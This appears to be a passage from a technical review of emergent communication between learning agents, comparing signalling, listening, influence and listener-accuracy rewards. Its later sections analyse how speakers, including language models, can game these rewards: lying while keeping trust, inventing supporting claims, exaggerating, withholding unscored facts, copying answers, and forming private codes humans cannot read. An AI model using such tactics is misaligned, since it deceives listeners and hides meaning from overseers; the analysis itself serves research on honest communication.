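The researchers also tracked how much each agent stood to gain from the channel during training. The listener's gain is the reward the best possible listener would earn with the current speaker, minus the best reward without a channel. The speaker's gain is the reward the best possible speaker would earn with the current listener, minus the reward of a speaker that picks symbols at random. In the A/B game, these gains are $\tfrac12 d$ for the listener and $\tfrac12 e$ for the speaker, so each depends on how much the other agent has learned.

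With no added loss, the possible gains for the listener and the speaker both stayed low throughout training. With the signalling loss, the listener's possible gain rose first and the speaker's followed, while the listening loss reversed this order. This is what you would expect if each loss works by giving the other agent something to learn from.

This task may have been an easy one for the signalling loss. The speaker saw only a picture of a digit, so a message that depended on what it saw would probably contain information about the digit. An agent that moves around sees much that its partner doesn't need to know, so its messages could depend on what it sees without helping its partner.

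### Treasure Hunt

The second, longer test used a map with four vertical tunnels and a treasure at the bottom of one of them. Each agent could see only a 5×5 patch around itself. Only the collector could reach the treasure, but the finder and the collector each earned 1 point whenever the collector picked it up. The treasure then reappeared in a random tunnel. At each of the 500 steps, the agents sent each other one of five symbols. A run counted as successful if it scored more than 13 points, the score of the best pair without a communication channel.

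| Added objective | Share of successful runs | Average reward, all runs | Average reward, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 12.45 | 14.67 |
| Positive listening loss | 0.64 | 13.94 | 14.95 |
| Positive signalling loss | 0.84 | 14.22 | 14.69 |
| Both losses | 0.94 | 15.14 | 15.41 |

Either loss alone made success two to three times as common, but successful runs scored about the same with one loss as with none. A single loss seems to matter more for whether the agents start communicating than for how good their code becomes. With both losses, successful runs also did better than successful runs with one loss or none.

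Many successful pairs still learned a poor code, a local optimum that small changes could not improve. Typically, the finder reported on only one tunnel and left the collector to search the others. In the run with the median reward among those with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported for the rest of the episode whether the treasure was there. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the best run, three of the five symbols were informative, one about the left side and two about the right, but none pointed to a single tunnel more than 56% of the time.

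To test whether the collector was listening, the researchers took over the channel after 100 steps and sent a constant symbol, the one most closely associated with a particular tunnel. They timed how long the collector took to reach a point in that tunnel just out of sight of the treasure. In the median run the time fell from 101 steps to 36, and in the best run from 85 to 41. The collector couldn't yet see whether the treasure was there, so this is good evidence that the message changed where it went. It also means a false message can send the collector down the wrong tunnel.

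### Why the influence reward did not help

Eccles and colleagues tested the influence reward in the digit task with six weights from 0.01 to 10 and several levels of the bonus for random behaviour, but none of the 50 final runs learned to use the channel. In Treasure Hunt, they tried five weights and found no significant improvement in task reward.

Their explanation is that a speaker can gain the most influence over a fixed listener while ignoring its own input, just as a speaker in the A/B game can earn the full influence reward by sending X and Y at random. Nothing pushes the speaker to send different symbols for different digits, so the listener has no more reason to learn from the messages than before.

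This can't be the whole explanation, because the listening loss doesn't refer to the speaker's input either, and it worked in 88% of runs. The objectives also differ in which agent they change. The listening loss trains the listener to react more strongly, which gives the speaker a clear task reward for sending the right symbol. The influence reward can only reward the speaker for reactions that the listener already has, and the researchers report that their speaker seemed unable to gain any influence.

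The influence reward improved results for Jaques and colleagues in Cleanup and Harvest. Their agents chose messages and actions from one network, so Lowe and colleagues' finding suggests that the messages may have carried some information about the speaker's plans from the start. But the Treasure Hunt agents also had shared layers, and the reward didn't help them. The two studies used different games and training settings, and their results don't show which of these made the difference.

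### Later tests and rival methods

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) used both losses as a baseline for their own method in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*. In one task, two agents each saw a photograph from one of ten categories and had five steps to tell the other which category it was. Agents trained with the two losses earned about as much reward as random guessing would, and so did agents trained on the task reward alone. The researchers say the losses need a lot of tuning for each task. They had an interest in their own method doing better, but Eccles and colleagues did choose their settings separately for each task, so it isn't surprising that the losses failed on a new one.

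Their alternative was to train each speaker to compress its observation into a message from which a decoder could rebuild the observation. The listener got no extra loss and learned from the task reward. These agents did better than the baselines across the tasks. Like the signalling loss, the reconstruction loss makes messages depend on what the speaker saw, but it is harder to satisfy with a trivial code. A speaker can meet the signalling loss by reporting any one detail that varies, but a decoder can't rebuild the whole observation unless the message includes the main things in it.

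Liu (2025), in *AI Mother Tongue*, goes further and asks whether signalling and listening losses are over-engineering. Agents in that system use a learned codebook, which turns inputs into strings of discrete symbols, and Liu reports that they develop effective communication without either loss. But designers normally train this kind of codebook so that a decoder can recover the input from the symbols, which already ties the messages to what the speaker saw. On this reading, the result suggests that codebook training can replace the signalling loss, but not that agents can learn to communicate without any pressure to signal. The result also comes from a single-author preprint that tests the idea on a task Liu designed.

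The problem is harder when the speaker has no stake in the outcome, because the task reward can't improve its code at all. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) includes an environment for this case, called Observer, in which one agent can see the location of a reward on a 4×4 grid but can't move and never earns anything. The other agent can move and dig but doesn't know where to look. Any useful message has to come from the speaker's own learning about the world. Liu describes an earlier method of this kind, by Yoshida and Taniguchi, which in an Observer environment outperformed agents that learned messages as ordinary actions.

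*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) adapts the signalling loss to messages made of continuous numbers and finds that it typically improves learning. In a negotiation game, however, agents kept alternating between using the channel and ignoring it, and they could already earn about 0.92 without a channel.

### Signalling and listening in recent work

More recent methods include losses closely related to both. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains messages to have high mutual information with the sender's own actions. The exact value is too hard to compute, so the method adds a network, used only during training, that predicts the sender's action from its message. The better it predicts, the higher the mutual information must be. This objective is the same quantity as speaker consistency, which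 rose in the matrix games while no agent was listening, so a high value is weak evidence that the messages help.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) focuses on the listener, using the mutual information between the messages an agent receives and its behaviour. The communication channel sometimes damages messages, and the aim is for agents to make full use of intact messages while limiting the harm from damaged ones. The original listening loss is low for a strong reaction to any message, damaged or not. Distinguishing damaged messages from intact ones does not identify false reports, though, because a false report can arrive intact.

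Researchers also still use the two ideas as measurements. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three agents search a grid for prey. One finds it and broadcasts a message. A second agent, which can't see the prey, turns around at the next step and heads for it.

With language models, it is hard to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of getting any message at all. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied models that pass each other their internal states instead of text. It tested the listener with no message, and also with a message of about the same length that the speaker had produced for a different problem. On a set of school maths problems, a message about the wrong problem lowered a small model's accuracy by 6.17 percentage points, and the right content added back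 5.17, so the channel's net effect was a loss of 1 point. On harder maths problems, the same model gained 15 points from the channel, but 8.33 of them remained when the message was about another problem. These are small tests, with 100 problems in the first case. They show that a listener can react to a message, and even do better because of it, without using most of its content.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tests whether language models listen to each other when they exchange numbers while playing strategic games. It measures the mutual information between the listener's action and the most frequent symbol in the message it received. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the researchers reassigned whole streams of messages between runs. Listeners' decisions were associated with the numbers other models sent, whether or not the researchers had presented those numbers as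 communication. Random numbers in the same format made no difference, so the listeners were not reacting just to the presence of numbers.

### Useless codes and exploitable agents

Eccles and colleagues say that most policies that do well on these losses earn little task reward. A speaker has a lot to report that its partner doesn't need, and a narrow channel can't carry all of it. They consider the problem even worse for the listener, since most ways of reacting to messages do harm, especially before the speaker has a good code. In the A/B game where state A has a 70% chance, a listener that always picks A is right 70% of the time, but one that takes a babbling speaker's X to mean A and Y to mean B is right only 50% of the time. The two losses are meant to get the agents using the channel, and training on the task reward then has to produce a useful code.

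All their experiments were fully cooperative. When agents have partly opposed interests, they warn, both signalling and listening can make an agent easier to exploit through the channel. A speaker whose words have to depend on what it knows gives information away to a rival, and a listener that has to react to messages gives others a means of steering it, which matters more if the speaker also earns an influence reward. They add that the problem may not be as large as it seems, because the losses mainly serve to get the channel started. (The printed sentence lacks the "not", but its opening "However" makes sense only with it.)

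How far this reassurance holds depends on the weight of the loss. Suppose the listener in the left/right example earns 1 for going to the correct side, the listening loss has weight $w$, and a hostile speaker names the true side with probability $q$. Compared with ignoring the speaker, going to the named side 90% of the time changes the listener's task reward by $0.8(q-0.5)$ and adds $0.8w$ from the listening loss. The listener is therefore better off trusting the speaker than ignoring it as long as $q>0.5-w$. It would do better still to go to the side the speaker doesn't name, but a listener that learns in small steps would first have to pass through ignoring the speaker, and the loss pushes it away from that point.

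In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues used a weight of 0.01. The speaker could then keep the listener's trust only by telling the truth at least 49% of the time, which would lower the listener's accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 0.3, the largest weight they tried there, the speaker could lie almost 80% of the time and still keep its trust, and the listener would find the correct side on about 26% of attempts instead of 50%. Designers could avoid this by reducing the weight to zero once the agents are communicating, but the weights Eccles and colleagues list are constant.

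## How can a speaker be rewarded for the accuracy of the listener's beliefs?

The influence reward and the signalling and listening losses do not depend on whether the listener's belief matches the true state, so a consistent liar can score as well as an honest speaker. A listener-accuracy reward is based on how well the two match. Designers can usually compute this during training because they generated the task and know the answer, even if the agents will later work on problems whose answers nobody knows.

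### The rise in the log score

Let $b_0(s^*)$ be the probability the listener gives to the true state $s^*$ just before a message, and $b_1(s^*)$ the probability just after it. The speaker earns

$$r=\log_2 b_1(s^*)-\log_2 b_0(s^*)=\log_2\frac{b_1(s^*)}{b_0(s^*)}.$$

The speaker's reward can be the rise in the listener's log score, or equivalently the fall in its surprisal. In the left/right example, naming the true side raises the listener's probability for that side from 50% to 90%, so the speaker's reward is 0.85 bits. Naming the wrong side lowers the probability of the true side to 10%, so the reward is −2.32 bits. An influence reward would be 0.53 bits in both cases.

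After hearing "left", the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that the speaker has earned 0.85 bits and a 10% chance that it has lost 2.32. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the KL divergence between the listener's new and old beliefs. This divergence always equals the accuracy reward that the listener expects under its new beliefs. So when a listener's actions follow its beliefs, as they do here, the influence reward equals the accuracy reward computed on the assumption that the listener is right to trust the speaker.

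Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, proposed a reward of this type for agents that have no message channel and have to signal through their moves. The reward is the difference between two KL divergences, each from the truth to the partner's belief. The truth puts probability 1 on a single state, so each divergence equals the surprisal of that state under the partner's belief.

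### What the speaker earns on average

Suppose the listener starts with a correct prior, meaning that its initial belief matches how often each state occurs, $p(s)$. Let $b(s\mid m)$ be its belief after message $m$, and let $p(s\mid m)$ be the belief it ought to have, given how the speaker really behaves. Multiplying and dividing by $p(s\mid m)$ inside the logarithm splits the average reward in two:

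$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{b(s\mid m)}{p(s)}\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{p(s\mid m)}{p(s)}\right]}_{I(S;M)}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{p(s\mid m)}{b(s\mid m)}\right]}_{\text{reading error}}.$$

The first part is the mutual information between state and message. The second is the average KL divergence between the belief the listener should have and the one it has, which is zero only if it interprets every message correctly. Here are the results, in bits, for a listener that always trusts at 90%:

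| Speaker | Information | Reading error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the true side | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Names the true side 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Picks a word at random | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Always says "left" | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Always names the wrong side | 1 | 3.32 | −2.32 |

The listener's level of trust is exactly right for the speaker that names the true side 90% of the time. A fully honest speaker still earns more, because its extra information raises the reward by more than the listener's slight lack of trust lowers it. A silent speaker earns zero, so with this listener a speaker has to name the true side at least 73% of the time to do better than silence.

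The bottom row changes if the listener adapts. As the listener learns the speaker's habits, the reading error shrinks towards zero and only the information term is left in the reward, so the consistent liar ends up earning 1 bit, the same as the honest speaker. The reward then favours informative messages but not any particular code. It favours the ordinary meanings of words only if something keeps the listener reading them that way.

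If the listener's prior is wrong, the average reward gains a third term, the KL divergence from $p(s)$ to the listener's prior. Suppose the listener starts out 90% sure of left, although left and right are equally common. A speaker that persuades it that the two are equally likely earns 0.74 bits on average without revealing anything about today's state. A speaker can therefore earn a high average reward by correcting a bad prior, even if its messages don't depend on the state.

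### Several messages in a row

Suppose the speaker sends $T$ messages and earns the rise in log score after each. The intermediate beliefs cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log_2 b_t(s^*)-\log_2 b_{t-1}(s^*)\big]=\log_2 b_T(s^*)-\log_2 b_0(s^*).$$

If the speaker first misleads the listener, lowering its confidence in the truth from 50% to 10%, and then raises that confidence to 90%, the speaker loses 2.32 bits and then gains 3.17. The total is 0.85 bits, the same as it would have received for truthfully raising the listener's confidence from 50% to 90% in one step.

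The cancellation fails if designers discount later rewards, as training programs often do. Suppose the listener starts out giving the truth a probability of 10%, and each reward is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before. The speaker earns 3.17 bits by raising that probability to 90%, then loses only 2.85 bits by misleading the listener back to 10%. The speaker has a net gain of 0.32 bits, though the listener's belief is back where it started, and it could repeat this indefinitely. Designers can prevent this by not discounting within a conversation.

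The cancellation also fails if designers reward rises in the log score but don't penalize falls. The speaker would then earn 3.17 bits for misleading the listener and then correcting it, compared with 0.85 bits for honesty. Chen and colleagues don't penalize well-founded statements that happen to lower a teammate's confidence, but when a speaker corrects its own false claim, they score the correction as if the speaker had never made the claim.

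Tian and colleagues measure each change from the listener's most accurate belief so far instead of from its latest one. Taking the listener to 10% and then to 90% now yields −2.32 + 0.85 = −1.47 bits. If the listener falls from 90% to 10% and stays there, the speaker loses 3.17 bits at every step instead of just once. The total can never exceed the final log score minus the first, so the speaker can't gain by lowering the listener's accuracy and then raising it again.

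Some facts are useful only together. Suppose the listener should go left if two switches are in the same position and right if they differ. Learning the position of one switch doesn't help it choose until it also learns the position of the other, so the running total gives all the credit to the second report. When several reports arrive in one message, Chen and colleagues score the message as a whole and then divide the value among its statements, partly by checking how much value would be lost without each one, which would give the two switch reports equal shares.

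Asking a question doesn't make anyone's beliefs more accurate, so Chen and colleagues reward a question by the rise in log score that a truthful answer would bring. They cap this rise at two bits and multiply it by the chance that the teammate who knows the answer will get another turn to speak. The speaker gets the reward when it asks, whether or not the teammate answers.

### Comparing distance measures

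Designers could measure the distance between belief and truth in other ways, and the choice of measure matters most when the speaker is unsure. Suppose the speaker has seen blurry evidence, is 70% sure that the state is left, and can choose the listener's belief. The table shows the average results for different choices if left is the true state 70% of the time.

| Listener's belief in left | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
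|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.00 | −0.88 | −1.10 | −∞ |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Listener picks the correct side | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With the log score, the speaker does best if the listener ends up exactly as sure as the speaker is. If the speaker is 70% sure, the average score for a listener's belief $x$ is $0.7\log_2 x+0.3\log_2(1-x)$. Its slope is proportional to $0.7/x-0.3/(1-x)$, which is zero only at $x=0.7$, where the score is highest. Pushing the listener to 90% gives a lower average score than leaving it at 50%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that matching the speaker's belief is best for any two-state question.

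With absolute error, the average error is $0.7(1-x)+0.3x=0.7-0.4x$, which is lowest when the listener is certain ($x=1$). The speaker therefore does best by making the listener certain of something the speaker itself doubts. Rewarding the speaker for the listener's probability of the true state, without taking the logarithm, has the same effect.

Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if a forecaster's average score is highest only when it reports the probabilities it really holds. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) lists the log and squared scores as standard proper rules, and the probability assigned to the outcome as an improper one. The same mathematics applies when the listener holds the belief and the speaker earns the score. Rewarding the speaker for the listener's correct picks is proper but not strictly proper, because the speaker neither gains nor loses by pushing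 the listener from 70% to 100%.

A listener that is certain of the wrong state gets a log score of minus infinity, and one such case would outweigh every other reward in training. Chen and colleagues raise any probability below 0.0001 to that value, which limits surprisal to about 13.3 bits. This makes the score improper, but by my arithmetic a speaker gains by pushing the listener to certainty only if the speaker is more than 99.97% sure. Squared error needs no such floor, but it doesn't split into information and reading error measured in bits.

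*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute error to score conversations, such as one where a seller tries to interest a buyer in a house with a list of yes/no features. Its *belief misalignment* is the buyer's total error over the features at the end minus the total error at the start, divided by the number of things the seller said. Absolute error can reward making the buyer certain, which is fine here because the seller knows the features. The measure would be a poor training signal for a doctor or a weather forecaster, who often can't be certain.

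If a seller is trained with a penalty for misalignment, dividing by the number of utterances could also let it shrink the penalty for a lie by talking longer. Suppose the seller convinces the buyer that the house has a garage when it doesn't, and the buyer's error on that feature rises from 0.5 to 1. The misalignment is 0.25 over two utterances and 0.05 over ten.

### Where the listener's belief comes from

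The formulas assume that the listener's probabilities are available, and designers have obtained them from at least five sources. All five require the true state to compute the reward, and some also require it to produce the belief.

| Source of the belief | Cost | Main weakness | Is the true state needed to produce the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian calculation | Low in a small artificial task, prohibitive in most others | Describes an ideal reasoner, not the actual listener | No, but the calculation needs the correct prior |
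| Prediction head in the listener's network | An extra output and extra training | May differ from what the listener acts on, and lags behind the speaker's habits | Yes, as a training target |
| Separate language model that answers questions about its beliefs | Extra model calls for every conversation | Covers only the questions designers ask | No |
| Trained stand-in reader | Training the reader, then running it on every message | Has quirks that the speaker can exploit | Usually, during the reader's training |
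| Listener's choice in a reference game | Almost none | Doesn't show how sure the listener was | Yes, if the listener is trained on correct answers |

Chen and colleagues use the exact calculation. In their task, each rating is poor, average or good, and the option with the highest total wins. The smallest case has two options, A and B, with one rating each. The task excludes the three ties among the nine possible tables, and A wins in three of the remaining six. If the speaker reports that A is good, two tables remain and A wins in both, so the probability that A wins rises from 1/2 to 1. If the speaker reports that A is average, A wins in one of the two remaining tables and B wins in the other, so the probability stays at 1/2. For larger tables, the program builds up the probabilities of each option's total one rating at a time instead of listing every case.

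Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains why this method rarely works outside such tasks. Exact updating requires summing over a number of cases that quickly becomes unmanageable and knowing how pieces of evidence are related. If two medical tests tend to go wrong on the same patients, somebody who treats them as independent will become too confident. Chen and colleagues also take every report at face value in their calculation, and they concede that a fall in surprisal does not necessarily make the language models' actual decisions more accurate.

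Tian and colleagues use a prediction head. Pairs of agents play with their current policies, and a *belief network* learns to predict each agent's hidden information from its past actions. The researchers then hold this network fixed and train the policies on the task reward plus a weighted accuracy reward, and the two stages alternate. They tested this on bridge bidding, where partners can tell each other about their cards only through their bids, against opponents who always passed. On 30,000 test deals, averaged over six training runs, agents trained with the accuracy reward eventually did better than agents with the same network but without that reward, although they learned more slowly at first. Training the belief network only once also gave worse results.

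A speaker can't always consult the listener's network. In a second test, a guide could see which of three landmarks a listener should go to, but could show this only by moving. Because the guide knew the correct landmark, it could compute the reward itself, using its own belief network and assuming the listener would draw the same conclusions. The guide learned to approach the correct landmark, and the listener learned to follow. Without the reward, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the three.

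Designers still use prediction heads. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains one on the true state of an agent's partner, which is available only during training. It also stops the task reward from altering the part of the network that holds the belief, because otherwise training could turn the "belief" into whatever numbers help the agent choose actions. The agent uses the belief for its own choices, not to reward a speaker, but the same precaution would suit an accuracy reward.

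Abdulhai and colleagues estimate the listener's beliefs by questioning a separate language model that reads the conversation and the listener's private information. To check their measure, belief misalignment, they asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with the ratings. A measure of how far the beliefs moved in either direction, similar to an influence reward, correlated at 0.74, and three measures based on judging single statements correlated at 0.58 to 0.67. With only 60 conversations, the gap between 0.74 and 0.79 is weak evidence that comparing beliefs with the truth improves the measure.

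They also trained a language model to reduce misalignment in the house task. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model, but its task reward was 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers consider this loss insignificant, and the scores do vary widely between conversations. But they tested the model with the same measure they trained it on, so we can't tell from the result whether it learned to inform the buyer or to get the right answers from the questioned model.

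*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) uses a trained model in place of the listener. The speaker is a teacher model that sees a maths or coding problem with its solution and writes an explanation. A small student model reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the log probability that the student then gives to each token of the true solution. The reward doesn't subtract the student's score from before the explanation, but subtracting it wouldn't change the teacher's incentives, since the explanation can't affect that score. The linguistic calibration method also uses a trained reader, which turns a text into probabilities for the answers to questions.

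In a reference game, the speaker describes one of several objects and the listener picks one. The listener's network normally computes a probability for each object before picking, so designers can treat these as its belief. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the probabilities come from how similar the speaker's word is to each object, and training raises the probability of the correct object. Many designers base the reward only on the pick, so the speaker gets the same reward whether the listener was 51% or 99% sure.

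### Ways to game the reward

A speaker can raise its reward by inventing a claim that makes the listener's belief more accurate. Suppose the speaker knows that the treasure is on the left, but its bare assertion would raise the listener's confidence only from 50% to 60%. If the speaker adds that a guard told it so, the listener's confidence rises to 90%. The invented guard raises the reward from 0.26 to 0.85 bits, and the listener now has an accurate belief about the treasure and a false one about the guard. A speaker that knows nothing can't gain this way for long, because its messages carry no information, so its average reward is at best zero when the listener's prior is correct. Designers can score the supporting facts as well, or follow Chen and colleagues, who reward only true statements that the speaker had evidence for and penalize inventions.

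A sceptical listener gives the speaker a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the speaker is 70% sure of left, and the listener moves to 60% when told "70%" and to 70% when told "90%". The speaker earns 0.03 bits more on average by saying "90%", because that brings the listener to the correct belief. This listener is better off, but one that takes the words at face value would go to 90% and lose 0.22 bits on average compared with hearing the truth. If listeners adapt, they will discount more heavily, and the speaker will exaggerate more. One remedy is to train the speaker with both types of listener. If each is equally common, the honest "70%" scores about 0.1 bits higher on average than "90%". Designers can also apply the log score directly to the probability that the speaker states.

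The speaker may also keep quiet about questions that nobody scores. If designers score the size of a house and whether it has a garage, but not whether the cellar floods, a seller loses no reward by hiding or lying about the floods. Even on scored questions, Abdulhai and colleagues' measure doesn't penalize silence. If a buyer wrongly believes from start to finish that there is a garage, that adds nothing to the measure. The seller gets some reward for correcting the mistake, but it may get more for selling the house. Scoring questions that the speaker can't predict would help, but it would take more calls to the model that answers them. Adding questions also doesn't ensure that they matter to the listener's choice. In simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), speakers rewarded only for the listener's beliefs picked true statements at random,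 whatever choice the listener faced.

A cruder way to exploit a stand-in reader is to copy out the solution, since language models tend to repeat what they have just read. To prevent this, Cetin and colleagues subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward, equal to the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities for each word of the explanation and those of the student, which has seen only the question. Copying the solution incurs a high penalty because the student would not have expected those words at that point. When they removed the penalty, the teacher did learn to repeat the solution, and students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1% on three sets of maths and science questions. Students trained with the full method averaged 49.5%, and the same model scored 39.2% before any of this training. Copying made the student's belief about each solution accurate without teaching it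 anything it could use on the next problem.

### Private codes

If speaker and listener both learn, they can also exploit the reward together by settling on a code that works perfectly between them but means nothing to anyone else. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured this with the small networks of the time. The speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and the listener had to pick the scene described. Both earned 1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one.

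The researchers compared a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker, with a fixed listener. They trained the fixed listener in advance on human captions chosen to distinguish the two scenes, and never updated it. They also tested each speaker with people. The table shows the share of correct picks on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Speaker | Joint training: joint listener | Joint training: people | Fixed-listener training: fixed listener | Fixed-listener training: people |
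|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the reward alone, with no English | 0.98 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Caption writer fine-tuned on the reward, with a penalty for drifting from its original language | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Learns captions and the game at the same time | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Picks one of 20 captions from an unchanged caption writer | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Picks one of 20 captions using a learned model of the listener | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

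The speaker that learned from the reward alone did best with its partner but no better than chance with people. A caption writer that had no reward and never played the game reached 0.78 with people, which was better than three of the five speakers that trained with a joint listener. The speakers that could only choose among ready-made captions did better.

Lazaridou and colleagues describe three ways in which the language drifted. Some speakers became ungrammatical and kept repeating the word "camping". Others used fluent English with the wrong meanings, such as "tree" for the ground. The third kind of drift, the hardest to detect, appeared even when the speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener picked the correct one. The pair had apparently come to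 use the sentence with an added meaning.

As more of the two networks could adapt, the joint listener became more accurate and people became less accurate. When only the choice of caption was trainable, the joint listener was correct 88% of the time and people 92%. When the image-processing layers of both agents were also trainable, the joint listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. Every message was still a true sentence in good English, so a check for false statements would not have found any.

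Training with a fixed listener rules out such agreements, but the gains may not fully carry over to people. Training on the fixed listener improved speakers that chose among 20 captions by 12 percentage points with that listener, from 0.81 to 0.93, but by only 5 points with people, probably because part of what they learned suited that listener's quirks. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a fixed listener doesn't correct for the speaker's tricks, but a listener that adapts to the speaker may develop a private code with it.

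In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) let the speaker and listener both adapt, but penalize each in proportion to the KL divergence between how it uses words and a default usage that both know. Suppose the default in the left/right example is to name the true side 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.15 bits for a speaker that always names the true side and 3.32 bits for one that always names the wrong side. Without the penalty, a pair that learned together would do equally well with either code, but the penalty makes the ordinary code better.

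The penalty still allows useful changes in meaning, such as calling a purplish colour "blue" when the only alternative is more purple. A larger weight keeps the agents closer to the default, and a small one lets them drift. Jacob and colleagues tested how well the model predicts people's judgements about what words mean in context, and it matched or slightly beat earlier models. They did not test whether it stops trained agents from forming private codes.

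More recent systems differ in how they anchor the meaning of messages. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* also trains the listener to use the speaker's word when it is the listener's turn to speak. This can spread one vocabulary through a group, but that vocabulary need not resemble a human language. In Chen and colleagues' system, language models play every role in the team, which could let them develop private codes. A frozen copy of a language model, helped by fixed rules, guards against this by extracting the ratings from each message before the Bayesian calculation begins. If the agents started using "good" to mean "poor", this parser would still read it as "good", and the speaker would lose its reward.

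## If a message changes what the listener does, has the listener been informed?

The influence reward and the positive listening loss both measure how much messages change the listener's behaviour, but a large change doesn't prove that the listener learned something. Lazaridou and Baroni come close to treating it as proof when they describe high causal influence, the measure that Lowe and colleagues proposed, as necessary and sufficient for positive listening "and thus communication". Lowe and colleagues require positive signalling as well as positive listening. In the left/right example, however, a pair can meet both conditions and still leave the listener worse informed than if the speaker had sent no message.

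### Three speakers and two listeners

I compare a speaker that always names the true side, one that always names the wrong side, and one that picks a word at random. As before, the listener goes to each side with the probability it assigns to that side. The figures below are my own calculations, not experimental results.

The fixed listener's baseline is 50/50 with all three speakers, so each message earns the same influence reward:

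$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.76-0.23=0.53\text{ bits}.$$

The listening measure is 0.8, again the same for all three speakers. The accuracy reward still averages +0.85 bits for the truthful speaker, −2.32 for the liar and −0.74 for the random speaker.

By contrast, a listener that has learned each speaker's habit believes the truthful speaker completely, believes the opposite of what the liar says, and stays at 50/50 whatever the random speaker says. After a message from the truthful speaker or the liar, it assigns 100% probability to the correct side. Influence is then $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit, the listening measure is $0.5+0.5=1$, and the accuracy reward is also 1 bit. With the random speaker, all three are zero.

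| | Fixed: truthful | Fixed: liar | Fixed: random | Adapted: truthful | Adapted: liar | Adapted: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Listening measure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information about the state (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy reward (bits) | +0.85 | −2.32 | −0.74 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Listener picks the correct side | 90% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

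With the fixed listener, only the accuracy reward separates the truthful speaker from the liar. The liar signals and the fixed listener listens, but goes the wrong way nine times in ten. The stricter test that Cope and Schoots propose would not separate the speakers either, because it checks whether the listener responds differently to different messages, and this listener does. With the adapted listener, all the measures rank the speakers in the same order, and the liar does as well as the truthful speaker even though everything it says is false.

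### When a shift in belief is a gain in accuracy

The agreement in the right half of the table is not a coincidence. Let $b_0$ be the listener's belief before message $m$ and $b_1$ its belief afterwards, and let $p(s\mid m)$ be how often state $s$ really occurs when the speaker sends $m$. The shift in belief and the average gain in accuracy are

$$\text{shift}=\sum_s b_1(s)\log_2\frac{b_1(s)}{b_0(s)},\qquad \text{gain}=\sum_s p(s\mid m)\log_2\frac{b_1(s)}{b_0(s)}.$$

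The shift and the gain sum the same logarithms, but the shift weights them by the listener's new beliefs and the gain weights them by the true frequencies. If the listener reads the speaker correctly, $b_1(s)=p(s\mid m)$ for every state, so the two sums are equal for each message and on average over messages. If the listener's starting belief is also correct, that average is the mutual information between state and message.

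When a listener misreads the speaker, the shift overstates what the listener learned by the difference between the sums. For the liar and the fixed listener, that difference is $0.53+2.32=2.85$ bits per message.

The identity could let designers reward the shift without knowing the true state, but it is about beliefs, and an influence reward normally measures actions. Shifts in beliefs and actions match in the example only because the listener acts in proportion to its beliefs. Suppose instead that the listener always goes to the side it thinks is more likely, and the speaker names the true side 51% of the time. A listener that knows this will follow every message, so the influence reward is 1 bit. But the message carries only 0.0003 bits of information, and the listener is right 51% of the time instead of 50%.

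The gain is also an average over states. Suppose the speaker names the true side 90% of the time, and the listener correctly gives the named side a 90% probability. Every message then shifts the listener's belief by 0.53 bits, including the 10% that are misleading.

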